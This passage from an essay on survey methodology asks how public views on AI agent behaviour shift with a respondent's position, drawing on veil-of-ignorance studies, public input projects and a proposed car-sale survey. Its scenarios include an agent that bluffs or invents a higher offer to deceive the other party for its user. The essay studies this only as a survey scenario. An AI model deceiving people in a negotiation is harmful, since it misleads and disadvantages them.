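Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness mattered more than attitudes to risk. In their first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, while mentioning fairness explained 51.2%. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers measured attitudes to risk with general questions and took the mentions of fairness from people's explanations of the choice itself. Someone who has just told an AI to help the worst-off will naturally call that choice fair. Fairness alone also doesn't easily explain another of their results. When 253 people knew that the other players were bots, and so had nobody to be fair to, those behind the veil were still more likely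 to favour the worst-off.

The Italian experiment is better evidence against the risk explanation. Participants had an equal chance of being any of the four people, so their chance of living was 74.5% if the car minimised deaths and 52% if it spread the risk. When the only outcomes are life and death, a selfish person should want the best odds of survival, however cautious they are. A third of participants still chose to spread the risk in the first scenario. Unless they misread the numbers, they accepted worse odds for themselves so that nobody would face near-certain death.

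*Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that cognitive biases affect both reasoning behind a veil of ignorance and the intuitions people use to test moral principles. If so, people wouldn't avoid these biases by skipping the veil.

The effect of a veil also depends on how the principles are described. Weidinger and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on the choice when they replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left people with only bar charts. A veil may also sometimes be unnecessary. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing care for newborns, compared veil questions with ordinary questions about saving lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports that the answers did not differ in the two test scenarios.

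### Binding rules, swapped sides and predictions

A simpler method is to ask people what rule should bind every agent, including their own. This rules out the most tempting answer, an agent that bluffs for its user while everyone else's agents stay honest. It doesn't make people impartial, because a car dealer and someone who buys a car every ten years will still want different rules.

Mentioning a rule can also change the opinion a survey is meant to measure. Bert Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, gave people a case in which a driverless car sacrifices its passenger. Some read that the law required cars to minimise casualties without favouring passengers, some that it required cars to put passengers first, and some that there was no law on the matter. People were more likely to think the sacrifice was morally required when they believed the law required impartiality. A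 pollster who writes "Under the new rules, all agents must..." instead of "Should the law require this?", which leaves the matter open, may therefore produce some of the agreement the poll reports.

Swapping the sides in a question shows how much a person's sense of fairness depends on which side they are on. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which Chinese and American participants divided the cost of fighting climate change between their countries. Both groups thought the United States should pay more than half, but the Chinese participants said much more and the Americans only somewhat more. A survey of only one group would have found a clear principle about who should pay more, but missed that the share people considered fair depended on which country was theirs.

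Researchers can also ask the same person twice, first as the seller and later as the buyer. Only this method lets them count the people who change their answers. But respondents can tell what is being tested. Some will repeat their first answer to look consistent, while others will assume the researcher expects a different one. Randomising which side comes first helps, because researchers can then compare the first answers as in an ordinary experiment, without either pressure.

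Paying people to predict the most common judgement, as Niszczota and Antoniou did, measures what they believe others think, and a whole public can be wrong about that. The method could still be useful alongside a swap of sides. If buyers and sellers predict the same answer but prefer different ones, they know the shared norm and dislike how it affects them. If their predictions also differ, there may be no shared norm.

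### What public input projects have asked

Several AI developers have asked the public directly how AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for an AI model. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's. Anthropic reported that the result overlapped by about half with the constitution it had written itself, and that a model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable. Because the rules were for "the AI" in general, a person could vote both for an AI that serves its user and for one that harms nobody, without saying which should take priority when a user bargains against someone else.

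OpenAI's collective alignment project (2025) had more than 1,000 people around the world rank possible answers to the same prompts, both by personal preference and by what they thought best for the world. OpenAI found that participants largely agreed with its Model Spec, and it revised the document on some points where they didn't. Of all these projects, this comes closest to asking each person from two positions. But judging what is best for the world means taking an impartial standpoint, which differs from the position of someone on the other side, such as the tenant reading an email from a landlord's agent.

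The most relevant project is a forum on AI agents that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in November 2025. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people from India and the United States took part, and the partners also included Microsoft, PayPal, DoorDash, Oracle and Cohere. In a deliberative forum, people read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The organisers compare participants' opinions before and after this process. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were more cautious about medicine and finance, where they wanted safeguards such as approving an action before the agent completes it.

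Deliberation should make answers more stable over time and across wordings, because people who understand an agent guess less. Whether it also makes answers more stable when people change sides depends on the questions. This forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both are useful to a payments company, but they put participants in the user's place. The Collective Intelligence Project ran a related round of its own surveys to learn what limits agents should have "when they act on behalf of users", as it explains in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. An agent acting for one user often affects somebody else, but people answering that question aren't prompted to imagine being that person.

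Earlier forums had a similar focus, including one on chatbots that Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report on in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* finds a recurring theme in the forums on chatbots and agents: people are open to many uses as long as they are properly informed.

A month before the forum on agents, which dealt with AI that works for people, the Stanford lab had asked people about AI that judges them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation on a Colorado law about algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring. It had 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, plus control groups. The people, the technology and the questions all differed between the two events, so comparing their results can't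 isolate the effect of changing sides. None of these projects seems to have kept the agent the same and varied only whose it was.

### Should positional preferences count?

All of this assumes that an answer is worth less if it changes with a person's position, but there is a respectable case against that assumption. Someone who lives under a flight path has a good reason to oppose night flights, and few people would say the objection should be ignored because that person would feel differently living elsewhere. On this view, a fair arrangement has to reconcile people's interests, so a survey that filters them out discards what a negotiator most needs to know.

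Suppose landlords use agents to negotiate rents. The invented numbers below show what three possible rules would be worth to each side.

| Rule for the agent | Landlord | Tenant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| May bluff | +6 | −4 | 1 |
| May keep secrets but not lie | +4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Must disclose everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone behind the veil, with an equal chance of being a landlord or a tenant, would choose secrecy without lies, which has the best average. If the two sides bargained, with full disclosure as the fallback, tenants would refuse that rule without compensation, such as a rent reduction, worth more than 1. Landlords would still gain if the compensation cost them less than 4. Bargaining could therefore lead to the same rule, but with compensation that the veil answer gives no reason to pay. The compensation matters because landlords and tenants don't swap roles, so a tenant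 doesn't get the average.

Bargaining is biased too, because it favors the side that can wait. A tenant whose lease ends on Friday may accept a reduction of 1.1 from a landlord who has other applicants, which leaves the landlord with nearly all of the gain. People affected by someone else's agent may not know it, and then they can't bargain at all. Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to exclude such advantages. Still, to correct for unequal bargaining power, a developer has to know what each side stands to lose, so answers from people who know their side are worth collecting even for someone who thinks an impartial rule should decide.

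### A survey that keeps the sides apart

A survey could measure all three kinds of stability with a short scenario. In one version, the respondent is selling a car, and an AI agent acting for them tells the buyer about a higher offer that doesn't exist. In the other, the respondent is buying the car, and the seller's agent says the same to them. The survey would work like this:

- Every question names the agent's principal, so nobody has to guess whom it serves.
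- Chance decides whether a respondent answers first as the seller or as the buyer. They answer from the other position a week later, when they are less likely to be matching their first answer.
- Half of the respondents read about a human broker throughout, which shows how much of the gap is specific to AI.
- Some respondents get a second wording of the same facts, and some get exactly the same question again after two weeks.
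- At the end, everyone says what rule should bind all agents, including their own.

Interpreting the other answers requires asking the same question twice, to see how many people change their answer anyway. In the invented table of 1,000 people, 300 accepted only their own agent and 50 accepted only the rival's. Suppose 12% of people also change their answer when the question stays the same. If the total number who accept stays the same too, about 60 people switch in each direction. The 50 who accepted only the rival's agent may then be entirely noise, but the 300 are clearly too many for noise alone to explain.

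Asking each person twice also makes the gap easier to measure, but measuring how much of it is specific to AI still takes a large sample. If 35% of people change their answer between positions in both the human and AI versions, a survey with 600 people in each version could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points between the two gaps. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,800 people in each.

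The report should then give the answers by position. In the invented figures, 60% of people accept the agent when it acts for them, 35% accept it when it acts for a rival, and 30% accept it in both cases. Averaging the first two figures would give 47.5%, which is not the acceptance rate in either position. The report should list support for a common rule separately.
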